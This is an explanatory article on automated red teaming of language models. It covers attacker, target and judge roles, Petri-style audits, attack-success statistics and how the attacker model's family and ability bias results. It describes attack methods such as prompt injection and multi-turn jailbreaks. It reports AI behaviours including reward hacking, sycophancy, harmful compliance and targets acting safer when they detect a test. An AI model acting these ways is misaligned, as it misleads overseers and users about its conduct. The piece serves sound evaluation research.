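# Does the choice of attacker model bias automated safety evaluations?

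## How one model tests another for safety

In automated red teaming, one language model searches for failures in another. The term comes from security work, where a red team plays the adversary so that an organisation can find its weaknesses. AI developers automated the process because human testers are expensive and because the volume of possible behaviours now far exceeds what people can check by hand, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2025.

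An automated safety test normally involves three models. The attacker writes inputs meant to make the target, the model under test, fail. The judge reads the target's response and decides whether it counts as a failure and, if so, how bad it is. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the same three as the foundational parts of the method. Because the attacker has its own training history and habits, a test result describes how the target responded to that particular attacker. A test with a single attacker cannot show whether another attacker would have produced a different result.

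### The attack loop

A typical attack runs as follows:

1. A researcher supplies a goal, for instance that the target should disclose data its instructions tell it to protect.
2. The attacker writes an input intended to bring this about.
3. The target responds.
4. The judge compares the response with a definition of failure and returns a verdict or a score.
5. The attacker receives the response and the verdict, revises its input and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its allowance of attempts.

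*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current system, an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the target reads during a task, such as a web page or a file. The attacker drafts an attack, submits it to the target through a software tool, receives a record of what the target did and feedback from judge models, and revises the draft. A preliminary experiment with a different, untrained attacker compared this cycle with independent attempts that didn't use earlier results. For the same number of queries, revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with more queries. An attacker's score therefore depends partly on how well it revises an attack after a refusal, as well as on the quality of its first idea.

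The method dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. The researchers used Gopher itself as the attacker to write half a million questions, put them to the chatbot, and ran the answers through a classifier trained to detect offensive language. About 3.7% of the questions (18,444) drew an offensive reply. When they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning to provoke such replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. Perez and colleagues also warned that a biased attacker would write more tests about some topics and groups than about others. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, which they reasoned would probably include a few on any given subject.

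### Audits that simulate a situation

An attack of this kind aims at a forbidden outcome chosen in advance, but many of the failures that concern developers do not fit that pattern. A model may flatter a user into a bad decision, misreport its own work, or take a drastic step that nobody requested. To find out whether it will, a tester has to put the model in a situation where the behaviour could arise and watch what it does. An auditor is an attacker that builds such a situation, usually over many turns of conversation, and plays every part except the target's.

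The best-known auditing tool is Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders would regard the tool's results as neutral.

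A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. The example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the auditor model play a user near the start of a manic episode and test whether the target model will go along with destructive plans. The auditor invents the user, writes the system message that sets out the target's role, declares any software tools the scenario needs and sends an opening message. The two models then take turns. If the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result without running a real program. The target receives only the messages and tools the auditor has staged, not the seed or the auditor's plan.

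If the target declines to help, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a gentler version of the request. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but is removed from the target's. The audit ends when the auditor closes it or when it reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default. The judge then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, such as sycophancy or concerning behaviour, and justifies each score in writing. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions.

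Some of those dimensions grade the audit itself. One flags cases in which the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario, another flags conversations stuck in a loop, and a third rates how plausible the set-up looked. A low misconduct score means little if the auditor never created an opportunity for misconduct, and Meridian Labs advises users to check these dimensions before trusting the others.

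Petri leaves far more to the attacker model, or auditor, than a fixed list of questions does. Two auditors that start from the same seed will invent different users, documents and pressures, and even a single auditor will hold a different conversation with each target. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) identifies realism as a key limitation of such audits, because an auditor that has to construct an environment from nothing may produce contrived events, inconsistencies and cues that the target is being tested. A target that detects the test may behave better than it otherwise would, so an unrealistic scenario can make a model look safer. Petri's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, says that the choice of model for each role matters more than any other setting, and that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits.

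The method does not require the three models to come from different developers. In the 2022 experiment, Gopher was both attacker and target, and the classifier was a smaller Gopher. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how training data affects later behaviour, used Petri with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as auditor and judge and versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as targets. Models from one developer that share a lineage, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen, form a model family. If using an attacker and target from the same family changes what a test finds, a study that uses one family in every role cannot detect the change.

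### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarize an attack's results by its attack success rate. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the classical formula, which is the fraction of test cases in which the target complied. Studies differ in how they judge compliance. Some search the response for stock phrases of refusal, and others have a language model decide.

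Tests also differ in how many attempts they allow per case, which can matter more than anything the attacker does. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an invented test of 100 cases, target A has a 2% chance of failing each attempt at any case, while target B always fails on five cases and never on the other 95.

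| Attempts allowed per case | Target A, expected rate | Target B, expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |

Target A looks safer with one attempt per case but much worse with ten, even though neither model has changed. Both figures are correct. The first measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and the second measures in how many cases a persistent adversary could eventually succeed.

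Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same confusion in published work. One well-known study reported that its attack was better than a rival, with success rates of 89% and 31%, but its own attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also put a set of requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and at least one answer counted as a failure for 83% of the requests. The study that first published those requests had reported 31% from a single attempt at each. A comparison of two attackers is therefore valid only if both had the same number of attempts. An attacker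 that revises its input also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, so the formula will tend to understate its success over many attempts.

The judge can distort the measured rate too. Suppose a target fails in a share *α* of cases, and the judge flags a share *t* of those failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless responses. The expected measured rate is then *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two targets each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first target and mostly missed failures on the second. Comparisons between attackers can be distorted in the same way, because different attacks draw out different styles of response, and a judge that misreads one style will overstate or understate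 the success rate of the attacker that elicits it.

### What a different attacker could change

Suppose a laboratory replaces its attacker model but keeps the same targets, judge and number of attempts. The scores might all rise or fall together, or the targets might change places in the ranking. Or the old attacker might have missed some kinds of failure entirely, so that no score reflected them.

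Changing the attacker model can shift scores substantially. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a companion tool to Petri that measures how often a chosen behaviour appears. To check it, they gave models odd traits through hidden instructions, had Claude Opus 4.1 write the test scenarios and judge the results, and let four models conduct the conversations. For one trait, escalating cheerfulness, the scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by only one point out of ten when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, but by about six points with the other three models. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports a bigger gap for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a harm score of 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under its own auditing system. That comparison is harder to interpret because the ANCHOR system also lets the target operate real software, which Petri simulates. Scores can also shift when the attacker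 model stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found that scores were highly sensitive to configuration, including the background material they gave the auditor.

If an auditor model shifted every target's score by the same amount, estimates of how often a model misbehaves would be wrong, but comparisons between targets would still hold. *Alignment Forecasting*, for example, compared versions of one model under one auditor, so a constant error would cancel out of the differences. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) likewise treats the tool's scores as useful mainly for comparison.

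Comparisons between target models fail when the attacker model works better against some targets than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests how this could happen, although it varied the attack technique and the subject, not the attacker model. Of the three Claude models it tested, Opus 4.8 was the weakest on cybersecurity, where 9.24% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.28% and 1.17% for the two Fable models. Fable 5.1 was the weakest in seven of the ten categories of harm but the strongest on child safety. The three models' results were completely separate under persuasion attacks and close together under adaptive search. The ranking would therefore depend on which subjects or techniques an attacker model favored, and a reader who saw only the overall success rate would have no reason to suspect this.

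An attacker can miss some of a target's failures. Its coverage is the share of existing failures that it finds, and its blind spots are the kinds of failure it tends not to look for or not to find. Attackers differ in where they look. When Gupta and colleagues gave several models the same instructions for writing politically themed test questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A target that failed only on heavily slanted questions could therefore do well on a test that GPT-5 wrote.

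Missing a failure because no attacker provoked it is the hardest of the three errors to notice. When two attackers produce different scores or rank the targets differently, anyone can compare the figures. A failure that no attacker provoked leaves no transcript, and the target gets the same score a safe model would. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If their tools and methods do not match the threats the bank actually faces, a vault that stays shut gives a false sense of security. Perez and colleagues had noted a similar limit in their own method in 2022, when they wrote that a clean result is evidence of low risk only for the kind of cases tested.

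Running the same attacker for longer does not solve the problem. In the formula above, if an attacker's chance of provoking a particular failure is zero, it stays zero for any number of attempts, and the extra runs only make the incomplete figure look more precise. A second attacker helps if it searches elsewhere. To measure how much an attacker misses, researchers need targets whose faults are already recorded, and Gupta and colleagues note that no such record exists for ordinary models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, which the models do not disclose when asked. Researchers can use these models to count an attacker's misses, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to implant.

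## Separating the attacker's effect from the target's

A high attack success rate can mean that the attacker is strong, that the target is weak, or that this attacker works unusually well on this target. Researchers cannot tell which from a single score, so they need to run several attackers against several targets.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every attacker meets every target, with the same test cases, judge and number of attempts throughout. The results form a grid with one row per attacker and one column per target. A common way to analyse such a grid treats each result as a sum of four parts:

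logit(*p*) = overall level + attacker strength + target weakness + pair term

Here *p* is the success rate of one attacker against one target. Attacker strength is how far that attacker's results lie above or below average across all targets. Target weakness is how far that target's results lie above or below average across all attackers. The pair term is the difference between this combination's result and the one predicted from attacker strength and target weakness. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Researchers use it because adding effects to a raw percentage could give a predicted success rate below 0% or above 100%.

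The own-family effect is the part of the pair term tied to shared family:

pair term = *δ* × (1 if attacker and target share a family, 0 if not) + remainder

A positive *δ* means that attackers provoke more failures in related models than the attacker's general strength and the target's general weakness predict, and a negative *δ* means they provoke fewer. The remainder covers every other reason for a good or bad match, such as an attacker that writes convincing business documents being paired with a target that accepts them as genuine.

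*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, applied a formula of this form to judges. It used 7,489 verdicts to estimate how strict each judge was, how often each model's responses failed, and a single term for whether the judge and the model were from the same family. That term was negative, so judges were somewhat less likely to mark a response unacceptable when it came from their own family. The psychologist David Kenny and colleagues proposed the general approach in the 1980s for data on pairs of people, with an actor effect, a partner effect and an effect for the particular pair, according to *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026).

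Using the logit affects what counts as a pair term. Suppose a weak attacker succeeds 2% of the time against target X and 10% against target Y, and a strong attacker succeeds 20% of the time against X. With no pair term, the formula predicts that the strong attacker will succeed 58% of the time against Y. The gap between the targets is 8 percentage points for the weak attacker and 38 for the strong one, but the odds ratio between the targets is the same for both. Someone comparing raw percentages would conclude that the strong attacker is especially effective against Y, even though the pair term is zero.

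The logit is infinite when an attacker always or never succeeds. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore moves such results inward by half a trial, so that no successes in 20 trials counts as 2.5%. Results from few runs are also unreliable. *ACEA* (2026), a platform that sets attackers against defended models, ran one combination three times and recorded success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. Its grid was also not properly crossed, because its attacker changes as the contest proceeds and one column of results came from a different stage of the attacker than the other three. That column differs from the others in both attacker and target, so *ACEA* drew its main comparison from two columns that shared an attacker stage.

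### Why one attacker is not enough

When a study uses only one attacker to compare two targets, the attacker's general strength cancels out. The remaining difference is the difference in the targets' general weakness plus the difference in their pair terms, the effects specific to each attacker-target pair. More runs measure this sum more precisely but cannot separate its two parts. Adding targets does not help either, because each one adds another unknown weakness.

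Many studies test several targets with a single attacker. *AMT-X* (2026) used only Gemini 2.5 Flash to attack six models from several providers, and ran the whole experiment three times to measure random variation. Even if the results are stable across those runs, another attacker might rank the six models in a different order. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the auditor and all the targets were GPT models, and average scores for concerning behaviour ranged from 2.82 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale. Any effect of the auditor and target belonging to the same model family is included in all of those scores, and the study couldn't check whether that effect was the same for each version of the target.

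*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a one-row comparison can mislead. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between responses from every pair of families. When favouritism was measured as how much more support a judge gave its own family than the others, Qwen scored 16 percentage points and Yi scored −0.4. But this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's responses, and judges in general preferred Qwen's responses and ranked Yi's last. Awuni and colleagues then kept the responding family fixed and compared judges, asking, for example, whether Qwen's responses got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both scored 7.6 points.

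That correction worked because each judge had one unit of support to divide in every comparison, so no judge could be more generous overall than another. Attackers face no such constraint. A strong attacker can succeed more often against everyone, so comparing attackers on one target mixes the own-family effect with attacker strength. Removing both kinds of general effect takes two subtractions. Suppose attacker A shares a family with target X, while attacker B and target Y belong to other families. The quantity of interest, which statisticians call the interaction, is

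(A's score on X − A's score on Y) − (B's score on X − B's score on Y)

Subtracting an attacker's score on target Y from its score on target X removes the attacker's overall strength. Subtracting a second attacker's difference from the first's then removes the general difference in weakness between X and Y, leaving only effects specific to particular attacker-target pairs. This comparison requires at least two attackers and two targets.

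Ecologists reached the same conclusion when they studied whether populations are adapted to their home environment. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) examines two popular measures. The first compares a population's success at home with its success elsewhere, and it overestimates adaptation if the home site is good for any population. The second compares locals with newcomers at the same site, and it overestimates adaptation if the locals are healthier in general. The paper recommends a model with terms for each population, each site and being at home, which is the formula above with different labels.

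### Two auditors and two targets

Slater and colleagues ran the smallest possible version of this design in their study of Petri. Their auditors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they chose for its capability, and Grok 4.5, which they chose because it has fewer guardrails. Their targets were Grok 4.5 again and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open model. Each auditor met each target in simulated coding work, with up to 60 turns per audit, and tried to elicit one of three behaviours:

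- harmful compliance, in which the target carries out a harmful instruction placed among ordinary tasks;
- reward hacking, in which it makes a project's checks report success without doing the work;
- sycophancy, in which it endorses a defective code change under pressure from the user.

The study ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and type of background material. Three judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and the study used the average. None of the judges shares a model family with an auditor or target in the study, so a judge's preference for its own family cannot explain differences between auditor-target pairs.

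The grid has gaps. Slater and colleagues never used GPT-5.6 as a target, because they expected high costs and many refusals, so Grok auditing Grok is the only same-family pair. For harmful compliance, GPT-5.6 also refused to act as auditor in two of the three conditions, which leaves no complete grid to analyse. The other two behaviours produced these average scores when the auditors had no extra material:

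| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | Grok auditing DeepSeek | Grok auditing Grok | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 1.68 | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.78 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 5.70 | 3.35 | 7.40 | 2.35 | −2.70 |

With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the Grok target scored 1.70 for reward hacking and DeepSeek scored 1.68. With Grok as the auditor, DeepSeek scored 3.85. If only the auditor's general strength and the target's general weakness mattered, the Grok target would again have scored 0.02 higher than DeepSeek, at 3.87. It scored 4.78, which is 0.91 above that prediction. For sycophancy, the same calculation predicts 5.05, but the actual score was 2.35. Grok as auditor therefore drew more reward hacking from the Grok target than expected, and much less sycophancy.

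Slater and colleagues designed their study to answer a different question, and they don't report either interaction. Both come from later calculations using their published averages. They reason that auditor and target build each conversation together, so their statistical model treats each auditor–target pair as a single unit and has no separate terms for an auditor's strength or a target's weakness.

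The study's published 95% intervals allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Each interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error of that average. For reward hacking, the standard errors are 0.25, 0.40, 0.54 and 0.57. The standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.9. The same calculation gives about 0.9 for sycophancy. The reward-hacking interaction could therefore lie anywhere from about −0.9 to +2.7, which is compatible with no effect. The range for sycophancy is about −4.4 to −1.0, which excludes zero.

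#### The effect of the scoring scale

A scale that runs from 1 to 10 can create an apparent interaction between auditor and target where none exists. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, both targets scored close to the minimum for reward hacking. If an auditor elicits almost no bad behavior from any target, the scores will be close even if one target is weaker, and the gap will look larger under any auditor that elicits more.

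Rescaling the scores could explain some interactions but not others. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on statistics in developmental psychology, explains that if the lines on a graph of the results do not cross, some change of scale that keeps the scores in order will remove the interaction. If the lines cross, no such change can remove it. The lines do not cross for reward hacking, where Grok was the more effective auditor against both targets. They do cross for sycophancy, where Grok elicited more than GPT-5.6 did from DeepSeek (7.40 against 5.70) but less from Grok (2.35 against 3.35).

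The results are similar when the averages are converted to a logit scale, with 1 treated as 0% and 10 as 100%. The reward-hacking interaction becomes +0.4 with a standard error of 0.8, so it is weaker relative to its uncertainty than on the original scale. The sycophancy interaction becomes −1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so its size is nearly three times its standard error. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, which addresses the same problem for pairs of drugs, recommends checking two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The crossing is less certain than the interaction, because the one-point gap between the auditors on the Grok target has a standard error of about 0.6, and a larger sample might find no gap there.

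#### What the sycophancy result could mean

An own-family effect could explain the sycophancy result. As the auditor, Grok might be poor at eliciting sycophancy from Grok, perhaps because it applies the kinds of pressure that the target already resists. But the four averages can't distinguish this from three other explanations that would make the interaction just as negative. GPT-5.6 might be unusually good at eliciting sycophancy from Grok or unusually bad at eliciting it from DeepSeek, or Grok might be unusually good at eliciting it from DeepSeek.

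Even if the Grok pairing is the unusual one, it uses the same model as attacker and target. Any effect might occur only when a model audits itself and not when it audits other models in its family. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it includes only one Grok model.

### Extra material affected pairs differently

The study was mainly designed to test whether background material makes auditors more effective. In one condition, the auditor could browse the real codebase of an open-source tool that checks database scripts for security problems. In another, it received transcripts of the target's runs on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark.

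Averaged over all pairs, the material had a large effect on reward hacking. The codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 0.28, and the transcripts multiplied them by almost 25. Slater and colleagues found no consistent average effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy. For all three behaviours, the effect varied between pairs by more than chance would explain.

The codebase reduced reward hacking scores from 4.78 to 1.32 when Grok audited Grok, and from 3.85 to 1.78 when Grok audited DeepSeek. It made no clear difference when GPT-5.6 was the auditor, since scores were already near the minimum. For harmful compliance, only the Grok auditor provided usable data. In those audits, the codebase lowered the Grok target's score from 6.47 to 3.83 but barely changed DeepSeek's, which was 7.73 without it and 7.80 with it.

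With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, adding the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.70 to 4.10 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5.00. DeepSeek looked clearly more sycophantic without the codebase, but Grok had the higher average with it, although the new gap is small enough to be chance. The auditor model and the targets stayed the same, so changing only the auditor's background material was enough to remove the original ranking.

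Repeating the interaction calculation for each condition shows which of the earlier results persists. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Material given to the auditor | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.91 (0.9) | −2.70 (0.9) |
| Codebase | −0.65 (0.4) | −4.60 (1.0) |
| Benchmark transcripts | +0.74 (0.9) | −2.81 (0.8) |

The reward-hacking interaction changes sign and is never clearly different from zero. The sycophancy interaction is strongly negative in three separate sets of audits, so chance in a single batch of 20 runs is unlikely to explain it. All three sets use the same four pairings, so their agreement strengthens the evidence that these particular models interact but doesn't show whether shared family is the reason.

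In a follow-up experiment, the auditors received the benchmark's abstract without any transcripts, and reward-hacking scores rose almost as much as they had with the transcripts. The auditors had apparently gained more from a description of the behaviour than from evidence about the target. Slater and colleagues then repeated the test with reward-hacking scenarios from an earlier Anthropic study and a different collection of codebases. When the original three judges scored the results, the codebases still reduced reward hacking in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer increased it.

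"Attacker strength" in the formula therefore describes a model together with its instructions and materials. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyzes 20,812 attacks and responses using separate terms for features of the attacker's instructions, such as their length and whether they include examples. A study that compares attacker models needs to give them all the same instructions or vary the instructions as another dimension of the grid. Slater and colleagues advise researchers to pilot an audit with several auditor models before relying on one.

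### What a larger grid could identify

A two-by-two grid contains four averages, and the formula with an own-family effect estimates four quantities: the overall level, the difference between the attackers, the difference between the targets, and *δ*. The formula therefore fits perfectly whatever causes the interaction. For this reason, Blanquart and colleagues advise against testing for a home effect with only two populations. If each of *P* families supplies one attacker and one target, *P*² − 2*P* independent comparisons are left to check the estimate, which is zero for two families, three for three, eight for four and fifteen for five.

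Those leftover comparisons matter because pairs can differ for reasons unrelated to family. With enough runs, almost any pair will depart somewhat from the formula's prediction. To attribute a departure to family, a researcher has to show that same-family pairs depart consistently, and by more than unrelated pairs do. Blanquart and colleagues therefore test the home effect against the variation among the remaining pairs rather than the noise between repeated measurements. By that standard, the standard error of 0.9 for Grok's sycophancy result is too small, because it reflects the noise between audits but omits the variation between model pairs, which a two-by-two grid can't measure.

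For the same reason, adding model families helps more than adding runs. Blanquart and colleagues calculated that, for a fixed number of measurements, the most powerful design had as many populations as possible and only one individual per combination. The grid did not have to be complete, but each population had to appear both at home and away, and the best balance was about twice as many away pairings as home pairings. An evaluator with a limited budget could likewise test every family against itself and two others. Evaluators have less room to add families than ecologists have to add populations, because there are far fewer developers of capable models than populations of a plant.

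A result from a few families can also depend on one or two of them. Rau, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population*, infected barley from several Sardinian fields with strains of a fungus from the same and other fields. One form of the fungus produced lesions about 9% larger on barley from its home field. When the researchers left out either of two particular populations, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

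Research on judges suggests that the same-family effect may also vary among model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs too generously, while Llama models scored theirs too harshly on faithfulness to a source text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges, but large differences between judges. If attackers vary as much, two studies that each took their only same-family pair from a different developer could find effects with opposite signs, and both could be right. A single *δ* would then be an average that describes no family well, and it would be better to estimate a separate *δ* for each family.

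Before looking for a family effect, researchers can test whether pair terms matter at all by fitting the formula with and without them and checking whether including them improves the predictions by more than chance would explain. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did this for a related question, whether the effect of where an attacker places malicious text depends on the target model. Allowing for that dependence greatly improved the fit.

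*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) varied the auditor, target and judge in the same experiment, using a set of Norwegian safety scenarios. It used Qwen3.5 models of four sizes and ran every combination in which the auditor and judge were at least as large as the target, repeating each one ten times. For each role, it divided the variation in scores that the role explained by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The target had the largest effect, but the auditor's effect was also substantial.

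Gautam and colleagues also found that judges mostly disagreed about the general level of scores, which largely cancels when evaluators compare targets, while changing the auditor altered the differences between targets. This is indirect evidence of pair terms, although the bounded scale may explain some of the change, since a very strong auditor pushed the scores of all the safe targets towards the bottom. The study can't estimate an own-family effect because its targets and main set of auditors all came from one family, and its statistical model had no pair term. The researchers later added GPT-5 as an auditor but had no GPT target to pair with it.

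Even a large and varied grid would measure a target's weakness only relative to the attackers in it. If every attacker overlooks the same kind of failure, the estimated weakness will be too low, and the pair terms won't reveal the error. The mix of attackers can also bias the estimate. If most attackers are GPT models and the analysis omits the family term, any tendency of GPT attackers to do better or worse against GPT targets will appear as a general weakness or strength of those targets.

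## Strong attackers, weak attackers and attackers that refuse

Model families differ in ability, and a difference in ability can look like a family effect. Suppose a laboratory uses its newest model to attack both that same model and a competitor's older one. The attacks will probably succeed less often against the laboratory's own model. Either the attacker may be worse at attacking models from its own family, or the newer target may be more resistant to attacks in general, in which case every other attacker would do worse against it too. Before claiming an own-family effect, a researcher needs to know how much of the result ability alone would explain.

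### How ability affects success

The most detailed evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, who tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs in 2025. Their 22 attackers were open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The 29 targets also included closed models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the individual success rates are now mostly of historical interest. The relationship between ability and success may still hold.

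Each attacker tried to elicit the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. It had up to 25 attempts at each, and one success was enough. Panfilov and colleagues used up to four published attack methods for each pair of attacker and target and kept the best result. A separate classifier judged the responses afterwards and gave the attackers no feedback. The researchers had first trained the attackers not to refuse, so that a low score would reflect poor attacks rather than refusals.

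They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from engineering to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). Targets with higher scores were harder to attack.

Each attacker also graded its own attempts during an attack, so better grading could have explained part of the advantage. To test this, the researchers kept two attackers fixed and varied the model that graded their attempts. Success within 25 attempts hardly changed. A better grader only made the top-ranked attempt more likely to be successful.

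The grid also suggests that an attack method's reputation can be due to the model that carried it out. Crescendo, which moves towards a harmful request over several turns, did very well in its original study with GPT-4 as the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues compared it with two other methods, PAIR and TAP, using the same attackers and a similar number of queries, and it did worse than both overall. They attribute its earlier success to GPT-4's ability.

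### The capability gap

To predict the result for a given pair, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as the difference between the two models' exam scores on the logit scale:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is about +1 when the attacker scores 62% and the target scores 38%, about −1 when those scores are swapped, and zero when they are equal. The logit gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, so a rise from 89% to 99% changes the gap almost five times as much as a rise from 20% to 30%.

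For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the success rate. The median line across targets is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

At a gap of +1, the right-hand side is 0.94, which converts to a success rate of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.94), or 72%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Logit of success rate | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
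| 62% | 38% | +1 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 38% | 62% | −1 | −2.52 | 7% |

These predictions cover about 25 attempts with the best available method, so 31% is not the chance that a single attack by an equally capable model succeeds.

The line is a special case of the crossed-design formula in which attacker strength is 1.73 times the logit of the attacker's score, target weakness is −1.73 times the logit of the target's score, and the pair term is zero. It therefore predicts attack success from ability alone. Suppose the laboratory's newest model scores 80% and the competitor's older model scores 60%. With the newest model as attacker, the predicted success rate is 31% against the newest model itself and 71% against the competitor's model. The laboratory would find its own model less than half as vulnerable even with no family effect.

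An outdated attacker can make progress in safety look larger than it is. Suppose an evaluator keeps using an attacker that scores 60% while successive targets score 60%, 70% and 80%. Predicted attack success falls from 31% to 17% and then 8%. With an attacker as capable as each new target, it would stay at 31%. The falling figures would be accurate for the old attacker, but real adversaries can use new models too. Panfilov and colleagues make a similar forecast for human testers, whose score they fix at 89.8%.

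Comparing several attackers on the same targets removes the general effect of ability only if ability matters equally against every target. The fitted lines, however, have different slopes for different targets. Where the slope is steeper, a strong attacker has a larger advantage over a weak one, and in a formula with a single strength for each attacker, the extra advantage will appear as a pair term. If most of the strong attackers belong to one family, this could be mistaken for a family effect. Researchers can check by letting the effect of ability vary between targets before adding a term for family.

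### What the exam score misses

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, while later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues left the four early models out of the median line. They suggest that safety training explains the difference, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained to resist attacks. All targets also received safety instructions originally written for Llama 2, which may have helped the Llama 2 models more than others.

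In the grid, attackers from other families also did badly, so a shared family between attacker and target can't be the main reason for these low success rates. Researchers who used only a Llama attacker might have thought it was. Targets with the same exam score can also differ greatly in weakness, so a study that uses a benchmark score to correct for ability still needs a separate weakness term for each target.

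The score is an imperfect guide to attackers as well. Success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam than with the science and engineering parts, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, found a large model that attacked very badly. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, ten turns to draw harmful instructions out of nine targets. For each attacker, they counted how many of 70 requests produced a response with the highest harm rating from at least one target:

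| Attacker | Requests with a maximally harmful response |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

Qwen3 235B often told the target its plan, which made the attack easy to recognise. It also confused its role and tried to prevent the attack it was supposed to carry out. A general-knowledge benchmark would not reveal either problem.

Special training can make an attacker much stronger than its general ability would predict, though much of the gain can disappear on unfamiliar goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that its best trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. On other goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. On the median line, the first improvement is equivalent to raising an attacker's exam score from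 38% to about 71%, and the second to about 44%. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different targets and goals.

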